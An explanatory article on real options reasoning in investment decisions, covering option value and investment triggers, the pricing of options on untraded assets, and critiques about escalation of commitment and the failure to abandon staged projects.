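# Critiques and misuses of real options reasoning

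## What a real option is and when waiting has value

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later step in a non-financial investment. A mining company with a lease on an ore body holds one, since it may dig next year, in ten years or never. So does a drug company that can stop a trial halfway, or a manufacturer that owns the empty plot next to its plant. Real options reasoning counts such rights as part of an investment's value, and values them with methods economists first developed for options on shares. Its best-known result is that a firm should often postpone a project that looks profitable.

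That result conflicts with the rule that business schools usually teach, which is to invest whenever a project's net present value (NPV) is at least zero. NPV is the project's expected discounted gains minus its discounted costs, with the plan fixed today. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, objects that this rule treats every investment as a choice between now and never. Most large investments can be delayed, and most are hard to undo. A steel plant makes only steel, and when demand for steel falls, no other steel company will pay much for it. A firm that invests therefore gives up the chance to see how the market turns out first, and Pindyck counts that loss as one of the costs of investing. The size of the loss is the project's option value, which is how much the freedom to decide later adds to a plan, compared with committing now.

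The same point holds for public works. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagine a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would permanently damage the ecology, but the government can reverse a decision to wait at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and most of the theory is about how large that margin should be.

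### From share options to strategy

A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a set price. The holder exercises, or uses, the option by paying that price, and lets it lapse if the share falls below that price. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, observed that a firm's opportunities to grow have the same form. The firm's outlay corresponds to the set price, and the finished project corresponds to the share. The project is the underlying asset, meaning the asset whose changing value determines whether the option is worth exercising. In the journal version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), Myers called such opportunities "real options", a name still in use.

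The value of a real option depends on who decides whether to exercise it and what that person stands to gain. Myers already warned of this when he explained why firms do not borrow as much as they can. Suppose a project costs 100 and the firm owes its creditors 30, due after the decision. Shareholders who put up the 100 gain only if the project is worth more than 130, so they will pass up one worth 120, even though it would add to the value of the firm. The holder of a profitable share option has no such reason to let it lapse.

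The idea then moved from finance into management. In *Finance Theory and Financial Strategy* (1984), Myers complained that finance theory had barely affected strategic planning and would have to be extended before the two could be reconciled. Luehrman (1998), in *Investment Opportunities as Real Options*, showed readers of the *Harvard Business Review* how to value a project as a call option, using figures from their ordinary spreadsheets and a printed table in place of the equations. Other writers dropped the valuation altogether. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, separate formal valuation from "real options reasoning" in a narrower sense, which relies on verbal argument and rules of thumb such as investing in stages, keeping many small bets open, and expanding the ones that go well.

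The looser usage makes the term less clear. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, identify four things that scholars call a real option: a component of a firm's total value, a particular project, a choice within a project (such as deferring it or changing its scale), and a heuristic for strategy. They regard the four as complementary. Trigeorgis and Reuer rightly apply a stricter condition, that an activity creates an option only if it gives the firm some claim on a later opportunity. A firm that starts a number of small, unrelated activities without gaining such a claim has no real options, even if it calls this an "options approach".

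### A worked example

Suppose a firm can invest 100 in a project that will prove to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal probability. The firm will learn which next year, whether or not it invests now. Ignoring interest, the project is worth 110 on average, so investing now gains 10 on average, and under the NPV rule the firm should invest. If the firm waits, it will invest only if the project is worth 150. Waiting therefore gives it an equal chance of gaining 50 or nothing, which averages 25. The option value is the difference of 15, which equals the loss of 30 that the firm avoids by waiting, multiplied by the one-half chance of that loss.

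If the possible outcomes widen to 190 and 30, the average is still 110 and investing now still gains 10. Waiting gains half of 90, or 45, so the option value rises to 35. Uncertainty raises option value because the firm gains more from the better outcome and can still decline to invest if the worse one occurs. The argument doesn't require the firm to dislike risk, since every figure is a plain average.

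Waiting was free in this example, but it rarely is. If starting immediately brought in an extra 20 of income during the first year, investing now would gain 30 and beat waiting. Pindyck gives a fuller example that includes the cost of delay. A widget factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory has an NPV of $300 if the firm builds now and $386 if it waits and builds only after a price rise. The $86 difference has three parts. Waiting forfeits the first widget, worth $100, but saves about $73 by putting off the outlay for a year and about $114 by not building if the price falls. Both savings shrink if the factory costs less, but the $100 loss stays the same, so the firm should build at once if the factory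 costs less than $642.

Pindyck also gets the $386 by valuing the opportunity to invest against a holding of widgets. This method works only if widgets, or something whose price moves exactly with theirs, can be traded.

### The investment trigger

Real projects seldom receive all their news on one day. McDonald and Siegel let the value of the project drift and fluctuate continuously, as share prices do in the standard models, and asked how high it must climb before the firm should stop waiting. That level is the investment trigger. Their solution, which Dixit and Pindyck's textbook of 1994 made standard, assumes that the cost is fixed and unrecoverable and that the opportunity never expires. The rule is to invest when the project's value reaches

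b/(b − 1) × cost,

where b is the root greater than 1 of

0.5 s² b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0.

Here s is the volatility, the standard deviation of the underlying asset's yearly proportional change in value, and r is the riskless interest rate. The rate d is what the firm forgoes each year by waiting, as a share of the project's value. Pindyck compares it to the rent on an apartment building, which goes to the owner and not to someone who holds an option to buy the building. If d were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however valuable the project became. If d is very large, the firm is effectively choosing between investing now and never investing, so the NPV rule is correct.

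The formula's derivation assumes that the opportunity to invest is worth a constant times V to the power b, where V is the project's value. The opportunity pays no income while the firm waits, so its whole return must come from growth, which must equal the interest rate after adjustment for risk. The quadratic states this requirement, with the first term measuring the growth from volatility and the second the growth from drift. Two further conditions hold at the trigger. The opportunity must be worth what the firm gets by exercising it, V minus the cost, and the two values must meet without a kink, or the firm could do better by acting a little earlier or later. Together these conditions imply that V divided by b equals V minus the cost, so the trigger value of V is b/(b − 1) times the cost.

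Pindyck's base case sets r and d at 4%. With a volatility of 20%, the quadratic reduces to b² − b − 2 = 0, so b is 2 and the trigger for investing is a project value of twice the cost. If a project costs 100 and is now worth 110, investing immediately gains 10, but the option to invest, kept open and used at the right time, is worth about 30. At a project value of 150, investing immediately gains 50 and the option is worth about 56. At 200, both are worth 100.

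These are large margins for unremarkable inputs. A volatility of 20% is about that of the stock market as a whole, and Pindyck considers 20 or 30% conservative for many projects. McDonald and Siegel give a rule of thumb that covers the base case: the trigger is double the cost whenever the variance (the volatility squared) equals the interest rate and the project's value has no expected growth. The abstract of the published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986), presents this doubling as the result for "reasonable parameter values". Other values give quite different answers, as the formula shows when r stays at 4%:

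| Volatility (s) | Trigger as a multiple of cost, d = 4% | Trigger as a multiple of cost, d = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 1.78 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.28 |

According to *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009), the trigger for investing rises without limit as volatility grows if the investor has no competitors, but the paper also shows that a rival can change this. So uncertainty makes opportunities more valuable and makes firms slower to use them. Pindyck sees both effects in the oil industry of the mid-1980s. Prices fell and the outlook became less certain, and companies paid more than ever for oil-bearing land while spending less on developing it.

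The effects of volatility and the interest rate depend on what else one holds fixed. McDonald and Siegel point out that if a project's value moves with the stock market, higher volatility also raises the return that investors demand, which can outweigh the direct effect and lower the value of the opportunity. Pindyck holds d fixed, so a higher interest rate lowers the present value of the postponed outlay and raises the trigger. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth fixed, so a higher rate also increases d, and the trigger falls. Neither version of the model is mistaken, but they give opposite answers to a manager who asks whether a higher interest rate is a reason to wait.

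Firms do seem to hold back investment when the future is unclear. Guiso and Parigi (1999), in a study of Italian manufacturers reviewed by Li, James and colleagues (2007) in *Real Options*, found that a rise in uncertainty from its average to the 95th percentile, at a given level of demand, cut planned investment by 15.3%. Caution alone could produce the same figure. The effect was strongest where equipment was hard to resell, which is more telling because real options theory predicts it. A firm that could always get its money back would gain nothing by waiting.

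### News that comes by itself and news that only investment brings

In all these models, the firm gets new information just by waiting. Economists call uncertainty exogenous if it resolves whatever the investor does, as with the price of oil or next year's interest rates. Uncertainty is endogenous if it resolves only through the investor's own action. For example, a company cannot find out how hard its new reactor is to build by waiting.

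Suppose that in the first example nobody can learn whether the project is worth 150 or 70 without trying it. A firm that waits a year faces the same gamble as before, with the same average gain of 10, and has lost a year. A pilot plant would help if it revealed the answer. The firm could build the pilot, continue only after good news, and gain an average of 25 minus the cost of the pilot. This is better than committing the full 100 at the start if the pilot costs less than 15.

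Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, compares the two kinds using construction costs. In the first case, a project costs $3 today, will cost either $2 or $4 next period with equal probability, and pays $3.20 when finished. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting gains $0.60 on average, because the firm builds only if the cost falls. In the second case, the firm must spend $1 on a first phase, after which the project is equally likely to be complete or to need another $4. The completed project pays $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so the NPV is minus $0.20 and the firm would reject the project under the textbook rule. But the firm can abandon the project if the second phase proves necessary, so it would be spending $1 for an even chance of $2.80. That is an average gain of $0.40, so the firm should start immediately.

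The second case depends on the option to abandon a project, which means stopping it and spending nothing more on it. Both kinds of uncertainty make the opportunity more valuable, but according to Li and colleagues, exogenous uncertainty favours delaying and endogenous uncertainty favours starting. Many projects involve both. Steel prices and safety regulations will change whether or not a utility is building its nuclear plant, but the utility learns how much labour and material the plant takes only by building it. Uncertainty about demand can also be of both kinds. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that a firm entering a foreign market may learn how customers will respond only by selling to them on a small scale. Anyone who argues for waiting because the future is uncertain therefore needs to say which uncertainty they mean and how it will resolve.

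### What the reasoning relies on

The case for waiting, or for investing in stages, relies on these conditions:

- The underlying asset has a value and a volatility that somebody can measure.
- The holder will really stop after bad news.
- For waiting in particular, the news arrives without the holder's having to act.
- The opportunity survives the wait.

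## Pricing an option on something that is not traded

Pindyck could value his widget factory against a holding of widgets because widgets had a market price. Shares have market prices too, so an option on a share has a single correct price. Arnold and Shockley (2010) give a small example in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance*. A share costs 10 today and will be worth 20 if the economy booms or 5 if it slumps. A riskless bond costs 9 and repays 10. Three call options, each on one share at a set price of 10, will together pay 30 in a boom and nothing in a slump. An investor can get the same payoffs by borrowing 9 and buying two shares. The shares will be worth 40 or 10, and repaying the loan will take 10, which leaves 30 or nothing. The shares cost 20 and the loan provides 9, so the investor spends 11, and the three options must cost 11 too.

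The package is a replicating portfolio, a set of traded assets whose payoffs match those of the option in every outcome. If the options sold for 12, a trader could sell them, buy the portfolio for 11 and keep 1 without risk. At 10, the reverse trade would earn the same profit. So 11 is the no-arbitrage price, the only price that allows no riskless profit. The calculation uses neither the probability of a boom nor anyone's attitude to risk. Someone who thinks a boom is nearly certain may feel that the options are worth 25, but has no reason to pay more than 11 for payoffs that cost 11 to build. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard formula for share options, extends this argument to prices that move continuously, with the trader constantly adjusting the portfolio.

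A factory or a research project rarely has a replicating portfolio. In their textbook, Dixit and Pindyck expect one to exist for most commodities, which have spot and futures markets, but perhaps not for research or for a new product unlike any existing one. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, has broader doubts, since firms presumably make many investments because the capital markets don't already offer them. One of Borison's examples is a textile mill that two advocates of option pricing had valued against a basket of textile companies' shares. The mill is probably riskier than the basket, and its value might even move in the opposite direction, since it may fall when the mill's competitors do well.

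### A close substitute does not fix the price

Hubalek and Schachermayer (1999) show in *The Limitations of No-Arbitrage Arguments for Real Options* that the absence of arbitrage may not narrow the price of an option on an untraded asset at all, even when a close but imperfect substitute is traded. Suppose a call option is written on a brand of crude oil that nobody trades, but a similar brand is traded. Let c be the correlation between the movements of the two prices. If c is exactly 1, the option has a single no-arbitrage price. If c is strictly between −1 and 1, even 0.999, every positive price is consistent with the absence of arbitrage.

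The proof splits each movement of the untraded price into a part that follows the traded brand and an independent part with weight √(1 − c²). Market prices determine how a pricing rule must treat the first part, but they don't constrain the second, so the rule can give it any upward or downward drift. A steep enough upward drift raises the option's expected payoff above any given figure, a steep enough downward drift shrinks it towards zero, and the drifts in between give every price in between. Nobody can make a riskless profit from any of these prices, because that would require trading the untraded oil.

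Hubalek and Schachermayer call the result economically absurd, since nobody would pay ten times the price of the oil for the right to buy it. They conclude that arbitrage alone cannot rule out such prices, so the valuation must also account for beliefs and preferences. This does not lead them to reject option formulas as useless for real assets.

Hedging with a traded substitute can still reduce risk. If interest is zero and neither price is expected to grow, the best hedge leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the variance of the option's payoff, where c is the correlation between the two prices. At a correlation of 0.9, the firm still bears 19% of the variance, or about 44% of the standard deviation, which measures the risk in money terms. The simplest hedge, which treats the traded brand as if it were the untraded one, leaves almost twice as much variance as the best hedge when c is close to 1.

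### Five valuations of one gas field

Analysts disagree about how beliefs should enter the valuation. Borison's 2003 draft applies five published methods to one undeveloped gas field in the western United States. A firm can acquire and develop the field now for $175 million, pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years, or do neither.

- The classic method looks for a traded twin. Borison chooses Newfield, a gas producer with twelve times the field's proven reserves, values the field at a twelfth of the company ($157 million), and applies Black–Scholes with the volatility of Newfield's shares.
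- The subjective method, which Luehrman's articles teach, uses the same formula with a value and a volatility that the analyst judges to be reasonable, here $225 million and 30%.
- The marketed asset disclaimer, from Copeland and Antikarov's manual *Real Options* (2001), treats the project's own estimated value, leaving out any flexibility, as if it were the price of a traded asset.
- The revised classic method uses the classic method if market risk dominates the project. If private risk dominates, meaning risk specific to the project that no traded asset tracks, it uses a decision tree with experts' probabilities. Borison uses the tree, because the main unknown is how much gas the field holds.
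- The integrated method sorts the individual risks instead of the whole project. It takes the behaviour of the gas price from the market and the quantity of gas from the geologists.

| Method | Net gain from developing now ($ million) | Net gain from buying the option ($ million) | Implied decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | −18 | −1 | Do neither |
| Subjective | 50 | 51 | Buy the option |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | 147 | 93 | Develop now |
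| Revised classic | 299 | 280 | Develop now |
| Integrated | 50 | 105 | Buy the option |

Each of the firm's three choices is best under at least one method. The published article, Borison (2005), in *Real Options Analysis*, still uses the gas field as its example.

The table overstates how far the methods themselves disagree, because their inputs differ too. The classic and subjective methods use the same formula, so the difference between −18 and 50 comes entirely from the inputs. The classic method assumes 100 billion cubic feet of gas, while the last three methods use the geologists' average of 145 billion. The marketed asset disclaimer and the revised classic method use the same forecasts of gas quantities and prices, but one discounts the income from immediate development at 13% and the other at the riskless rate, which explains most of the gap between 147 and 299. A fairer comparison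 would use the same geological estimates for every method. Still, a firm that chooses a method also chooses where its inputs come from, so it could see differences this large in practice.

### Guessing the volatility

An unlisted project has no price history from which to measure volatility. Some analysts instead use the volatility of similar companies' shares, as Borison did with Newfield. But a company owns many projects whose gains and losses partly cancel, so its share price may vary less than the value of any one project. Debt has the opposite effect because it makes a company's shares more volatile than its assets.

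Other analysts estimate volatility by simulation. Copeland and Antikarov advise building a spreadsheet of the project's cash flows, running it many times with random inputs, and taking the volatility from the spread of the resulting one-year returns. Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, found an error in this method. Each run simulates the project's whole life, so the spread includes uncertainty that will take years to resolve, but the analyst treats it as if it all resolved in one year. In an oil-production example, the method gave a volatility of 46.6%, but Smith found that 25.5% matched the uncertainty in the cash-flow model much better. The correction reduced the value of an option to buy out a partner or sell the firm's own share from $40.9 million to $19.7 million.

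The remaining source is judgement, and a rule of thumb shows how much depends on it. If a project is worth exactly what it costs and interest is zero, the option to invest at the end of a fixed period is worth about

0.4 × asset value × volatility × √years.

A two-year option on a project worth $100 million is worth about $14 million if volatility is 25% and about $28 million if it is 50%. The volatility estimate is a guess, so an advocate of the project can double the option value by doubling the estimate. The firm can later compare an inflated revenue forecast with actual revenue, but it can't check the volatility estimate this way, because a project has only one outcome and almost any volatility is compatible with it. A high estimate is also easiest to defend when nobody knows much about the market.

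The lack of a market price also makes it hard to decide whether to exercise an option. Bowman and Moskowitz (2001), in *Real options analysis and strategic decision making*, studied how the drug company Merck used real options to justify a research project. They point out that a real asset has no readily observable price to guide its owner when the option expires. Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2018), in *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, use a computer model in which managers must infer a project's current value from noisy signals. Firms that overlook the noise and learn in biased ways can lose heavily. Greater uncertainty can also lower an option's value so much that committing to a plan works better than staying flexible.

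The first worked example, in which a project costs 100 and will be worth 150 or 70, shows how this can happen. Investing at once gained 10 on average, and waiting for reliable news gained 25. If the news is wrong a quarter of the time, a firm that invests only after good news gains 15 on average. If the news is wrong two-fifths of the time, the firm gains 9, which is less than it would gain by investing at once. A firm that knew how poor its information was would ignore it and gain 10, so the shortfall comes from trusting the news too much.

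### Whether NPV assumes just as much

Copeland and Antikarov answer the complaint about missing markets by comparing their approach to an NPV calculation, which also estimates what an untraded project would be worth to investors, using a discount rate taken from traded assets of similar risk. In a passage that Borison quotes, they say their disclaimer makes assumptions "no stronger than those used to estimate the project NPV".

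Arnold and Shockley argue that a manager who rejects option pricing because nobody trades the project must also reject NPV. Shareholders will all want managers to maximise NPV only if there is no arbitrage and the new project does not disturb existing prices. For that to hold, some portfolio of traded securities must already match the project's cash flows. If investors can trade such a portfolio, they can also construct options on it that match options on the project. The match does not have to be perfect, because investors earn a premium only for risks that move with the economy as a whole. It is enough if the portfolio's errors average zero in each state of the economy.

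Discounting an option's expected payoff at the rate that suits the underlying asset gives the wrong value. Suppose that next year's harvest in a farming village will be either 200 or 80 bushels a head, with equal probability. Corn is worth more after a poor harvest, so the right to receive a bushel next year costs 0.625 bushels today if it applies only after a poor harvest, and 0.25 if it applies only after a good one. One person's whole harvest therefore costs 100 bushels and yields 140 on average, a return of 40%. A call option on that harvest, which pays everything above 50 bushels, will yield 150 or 30. It costs 56.25 and yields 90 on average, a return of 60%. A buyer who discounts the option at 40%, the correct rate for the harvest, will value it at 64.29 and overpay. The option is riskier than the harvest and needs a higher rate, but nobody can find that rate without first pricing the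 option some other way.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who trusts NPV and dismisses option values only because the project has no market. But it justifies only an estimate of what the option would sell for if it were traded, not a riskless price. Smith finds the disclaimer reasonable for that limited purpose. If the estimate is wrong, however, no trader can profit by correcting it, whereas a trader could with a mispriced share option. Borison adds that the method keeps the option's value consistent with the project's value but may misprice both. In the gas field example, the firm's economists expect gas prices to rise by 2% a year, and the method doesn't require them to check this forecast against futures prices.

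Unlike NPV, option pricing also requires an estimate of how large the surprises specific to a project can be. To calculate an NPV, the analyst needs only the project's average payoff in each state of the economy, because good and bad surprises cancel out in that average. They don't cancel for the holder of an option, who benefits from good surprises but can let the option lapse after bad ones. The option's average payoff therefore depends on the size of the surprises, which the analyst can't infer from market prices. So even if the two methods make equally strong assumptions about markets, option pricing relies more on the analyst's judgement.

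### Separating market risk from private risk

The best response is to use judgement only for the risks that markets do not price. *Valuing Risky Projects* (Smith and Nau, 1995) sets out what Borison calls the integrated method. The analyst divides a project's risks into market risks, which the firm can hedge by trading, and private risks, which it cannot. For market risks, the analyst uses the probabilities implied by prices. In the share example, a boom must have a probability of about 41% for the share to earn the same expected return as the bond, and at that probability the three options are again worth 11. For private risks, the analyst uses experts' actual beliefs. The analyst then discounts all the payoffs at the riskless rate.

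Suppose the claim pays its 30 in a boom only if a well strikes gas, and geologists put the chance of that at 60%, whatever the economy does. The claim is then worth 60% of 11, or 6.6. The 11 comes from market prices, so anyone who disputes the valuation has to dispute the geologists' 60%.

Some risks are of both kinds. Nobody can trade the future price of a new drug, but that price may rise and fall with the stock market. Smith proposes asking experts how the drug's price depends on the market's return, then weighting the possible returns by the probabilities that market prices imply.

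Smith and Nau also show that if analysts apply both methods correctly, option pricing must agree with decision analysis, the older practice of working backwards through a tree of choices and chance events. In his published article, Borison recommends the integrated method for projects that mix market and technological risks, but accepts the revised classic method as an approximation where one kind of risk dominates and resources are limited.

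Discounting private risks at the riskless rate makes sense for shareholders with many investments, because surprises specific to one project matter little to them, but not for an owner with most of their wealth in one project. Grasselli (2011), in *Getting Real with Real Options*, values the opportunity to invest for a risk-averse investor who can hedge only part of the risk. The freedom to wait has some value even if no traded asset tracks the project, so that value does not depend on replication. But it shrinks quickly as the investor becomes more risk-averse. In one case, with zero interest, 20% volatility and ten years to decide, a strongly risk-averse investor should invest once the project is worth 1.15 times its cost if no traded asset tracks it, or 1.42 times its cost if one tracks it with a correlation of 0.99. The standard formula, which assumes a perfect hedge and no deadline,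 gives 1.5. Higher volatility can also lower the value at which the investor should invest, because it adds risk that the investor cannot hedge.

### Why few firms use the models

Real options have not replaced NPV as the central method for investment decisions, although Copeland and Antikarov predicted in 2001 that they would within ten years. Horn, Kjærland and colleagues surveyed the finance chiefs of the 500 largest companies in each of Norway, Denmark and Sweden (*The use of real option theory in Scandinavia's largest companies*, 2015). Of those who replied, 6% used real options and 74% used NPV. In a survey by Saadi, Baker and Dutta (*Management views on real options in capital budgeting*, 2023), 36 of 214 Canadian firms used real options, making them the least used of nine techniques. Use has grown among American firms since the turn of the century, but NPV is still more common.

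Lander and Pinches (1998), in *Challenges to the practical implementation of modeling and valuing real options*, had already offered three reasons for the low use of these models. Managers did not know or understand the models, real cases often violated the assumptions, and the extra assumptions that made the mathematics solvable limited the cases the models could cover. They proposed looking for simpler frameworks that still capture the essence of the problem. The surveys mainly support the first reason, since the Scandinavian and Canadian managers blamed a lack of familiarity or expertise. Low use is therefore weak evidence against the models' assumptions, because many of these managers had never examined them.

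CFO magazine reported a Bain survey of 451 executives in which 32% of the users of real options gave the technique up in 2000, compared with an average of 11% for all the management tools in the survey. The integrated method's decision trees partly meet Lander and Pinches's demand, because managers can see each assumption in them, but Borison judges that method the most laborious of the five. A better valuation would not help a firm that fails to act on it, and some strategy scholars think the way organisations handle their options is a more serious problem than missing markets.

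## When staged investment is not a real option, and why projects are not abandoned

Firms invest in stages so that they can stop early and lose little, but staging saves nothing if the firm pays every instalment. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Adner and Levinthal criticize real options reasoning on this basis. They argue that a staged investment is an option only if the firm can and will stop, and that firms find it hardest to stop the exploratory projects to which strategy writers had extended the theory.

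They start with the share option, whose holder can do nothing to make the company more valuable and can tell from the share price whether to exercise. A firm waiting for the oil price to rise is in a similar position. But a firm developing a new technology faces endogenous uncertainty, so it has to "act and see", and its own work keeps changing what the project could become.

### Why nobody can prove that a project has failed

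Suppose a team spends a year on a new material and misses its technical target. The firm has learned that this team, with this budget, did not reach the target in a year. The project might still succeed with another year or another method. If the first customers reject the product, others may want it, or the same ones may buy it at a lower price. Adner and Levinthal compare this with Karl Popper's view of science, in which no number of successful tests proves a theory true. With projects the difficulty is reversed, because no number of failures proves that a project can't work, even though a single success would prove that it can.

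A share option also expires on a known date, but most strategic projects have no such date. A competitor may end the opportunity, but nobody knows in advance when. The firm therefore sets its own deadline and can always extend it. Extending the deadline also inflates the valuation, because an option is worth more the longer it lasts. Under the rule of thumb for a project worth exactly what it costs, assuming four years instead of one doubles the option value. Projects also do not divide naturally into stages. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that began a research project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue it.

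Executives and project managers also have different incentives. An executive with twenty projects is "holding the option" on each and loses little by ending one. The manager of a single project is "being the option", may suffer career damage if it ends, and often doesn't know what else the firm could do with the money. The manager's dedication makes the project more likely to succeed but also harder to stop. Managers at innovative technology companies told Adner and Levinthal that they struggled to shut projects down. One company had a "death row" of projects it had formally marked for termination but repeatedly reprieved.

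Psychological biases can also make managers reluctant to abandon projects. Escalation of commitment means continuing to fund a failing course of action after bad news. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) describes it as a variant of the sunk cost fallacy, which is treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. Gnutek's *Behavioral biases in capital budgeting* gives an example. A project has lost $2,000. Its manager can stop and collect $1,000, or continue with an even chance of collecting $2,000 or nothing. Both choices average $1,000, so a cautious manager who disregards the earlier loss will stop. A manager who still counts the loss sees a choice between losing $1,000 for certain and an even chance of losing $2,000 or breaking even. People tend to gamble to avoid a loss, so this manager is likely to continue.

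### What it costs not to stop

The project that will be worth either 150 or 70, with equal probability, shows how much the value of staged investment depends on stopping after bad news. If the project's cost rises from 100 to 120, it is still worth 110 on average, so its NPV is −10 and the firm should reject it. Now suppose that a pilot costing 10 would reveal the outcome. The firm invests after good news, gaining 30, and stops after bad news. The plan is worth half of 30, minus 10 for the pilot, which is 5, so the firm should run the pilot.

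That figure assumes that the managers always stop after bad news. If they sometimes continue, they spend 120 on something worth 70 and lose 50. Let e be the probability that they continue. Bad news comes half the time, so the plan is worth

5 − 25e.

The plan destroys value once e exceeds 0.2. If the managers continue half the time, it is worth −7.5. If they never stop, it is worth −20, which is the original loss of 10 plus the wasted cost of the pilot. An analyst who assumes the firm will stop can therefore use option value to justify a project that the NPV rule would have rejected. Adner and Levinthal warn of this kind of overinvestment.

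The same weakness does less harm to projects that are profitable anyway. At the original cost of 100, the plan with the pilot is worth 15 − 15e, so it breaks even when the managers never stop (e = 1). The danger is greatest for projects that look attractive only because of their option value, which are also the ones where real options analysis changes the decision.

### The price of stopping on time

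A firm can make a staged investment work as a real option by fixing the project's aims in advance. It specifies which market the team may try and which technical approach it may use, sets milestones and a deadline, and ends the project if the team misses them. Adner and Levinthal think this is feasible for a unit within a firm, but a whole firm could hardly commit itself to ignoring the opportunities it discovers. A project is less like an option the more its aims can shift, so they conclude that real options reasoning suits well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory or a licence to use an innovation, better than it suits a new technology with many possible uses.

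A firm with fixed aims may miss other uses that a failing project reveals. Suppose that one in ten pilots that bring bad news also reveals another use that would gain 60. A firm that always stops after bad news gives up this chance, worth 3 at the outset (half of one-tenth of 60), and its plan is worth 5. If it lets its managers pursue such discoveries, the plan is worth 8 − 25e. Discretion is then better only if e, the rate at which it leads managers to press on wrongly, is below 12%.

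For open-ended work, Adner and Levinthal describe an older practice called slack search. The firm sets aside a modest budget and lets its staff try ideas without approving each one. Senior managers step in when an idea needs substantial funding. Slack search doesn't solve the problem of stopping projects, but the firm hasn't justified the spending with a valuation that assumes it will stop them.

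### Three replies and a rejoinder

The *Academy of Management Review* published three replies in the same issue. McGrath and colleagues object first that flexibility means more than abandonment, since a firm can also expand a project, shrink it or design it for a different use later. They are right that some options need no abandonment. A power plant that can burn either of two fuels, for example, gains by switching to the cheaper one. But many other options require the same discipline as abandonment. An option to expand a plant is valuable because the firm can leave the plant small if demand is weak. If its managers would expand it regardless, the option adds nothing.

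Their second objection is that a firm learns as it goes, so its criteria for stopping should change too. They imagine a company that sends a boat up an unmapped river to look for gold. The captain cannot know beforehand how the river bends or how long the supplies must last. The gold turns out to be nearer the coast than anyone expected, so the company extracts it by rail instead of by water. A stopping rule written before departure would have been set when the company knew least. This is a good argument against rigid rules, but it makes escalation harder to prevent, because a captain who is determined to go on can present every setback as a lesson.

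McGrath and colleagues also describe a real project at a large organisation, which in 2001 planned a big, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, the short-range wireless technology, assuming that millions of devices would use it within three years. With McGrath's advice, the team decided instead to start with small markets where customers would pay for the existing technology. The organisation later added the project to an existing business and closed the separate venture, a change that was easier because it had sunk less money. The case shows that a project can change its aims and still stop, although it is a single case and one of the critics took part in it.

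Their third reply is that misuse reflects bad management and does not count against the theory. They list famous failures, including the Iridium satellite phone network and the online grocer Webvan, and say that nobody applied options reasoning to them in a disciplined way. This reply supports the logic of the theory, which Adner and Levinthal don't dispute, but it is a weaker defence of the valuations, because an option value is partly a forecast of what a particular firm will do. If a firm's managers would continue half the time after bad news, the pilot in the example is worth −7.5 to that firm, even if it would be worth more to a better-run one.

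Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that the situations that produce escalation fall mainly outside unregulated for-profit organisations. London's Millennium Dome fits this claim, but Iridium, Webvan and the technology companies that struggled to close projects were all commercial ventures. These examples show that the profit motive doesn't prevent escalation, though they cannot show where it is most common. Zardkoohi also argues that when returns are volatile, a firm must be free to choose when it exercises its option. The standard model of the investment trigger supports this for a firm watching a market price, but less so for a firm that relies on its own project team for information.

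Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, accept that decision-makers are biased but expect organisations to adapt. They argue that firms that ignore option-like investments do badly over time, so organisations invent rules of thumb to counter the biases. This is plausible, and many firms do have such rules, but whether the rules work is an empirical question.

In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) say that the replies treat a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. An investment that gives access to a known set of later opportunities differs from an experiment that uncovers new ones. When a firm is experimenting, an efficient procedure for ending projects loses some valuable discoveries. Adner and Levinthal's argument is stronger than the replies. Good management can lower e in the example and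 may recognise more of the valuable discoveries, but giving managers room to pursue discoveries also gives them room to continue projects for bad reasons.

### What firms do

Adner and Levinthal proposed a test of whether firms really use real options reasoning. Firms that do should abandon projects earlier and more often than others, and should have stricter mandates for project teams, formal milestones and more tolerance of failure. Showing that a firm increases its investment step by step is not enough, because ordinary learning would produce the same pattern.

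Much of the supporting evidence concerns how firms begin projects. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, examined a large sample of drug companies' patents and found that their research investments fitted options logic. The study examined why firms open new options, so it cannot show whether the companies also closed the bad ones. Evidence on losses is less favourable. McGrath and colleagues cite a study by Reuer and Leiblein (2000), which found that operating internationally did not reduce firms' downside risk, although options theory suggests it should.

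Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, come closer to the proposed test. They compared firms that drop some product-innovation projects during development with firms that don't. The firms that drop projects run more projects, and more varied ones. They also tend to release money in stages, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward efficient abandonment. This supports Kogut and Kulatilaka's claim that organisations can develop suitable rules, and it fits the procedures that Adner and Levinthal expected. The comparison does not establish that the procedures cause the abandonment, because a firm with many projects also has more candidates to drop and can see more easily what else it could do with the money.

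Dropping projects also seems to improve performance. In an earlier study, *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management* (2014), Klingebiel and Rammer found that a broad range of projects improved performance more when firms dropped the deteriorating ones. The effect was greatest for firms that aimed at relatively novel products. If Adner and Levinthal are right, these firms also have the most difficulty knowing when to abandon a project.

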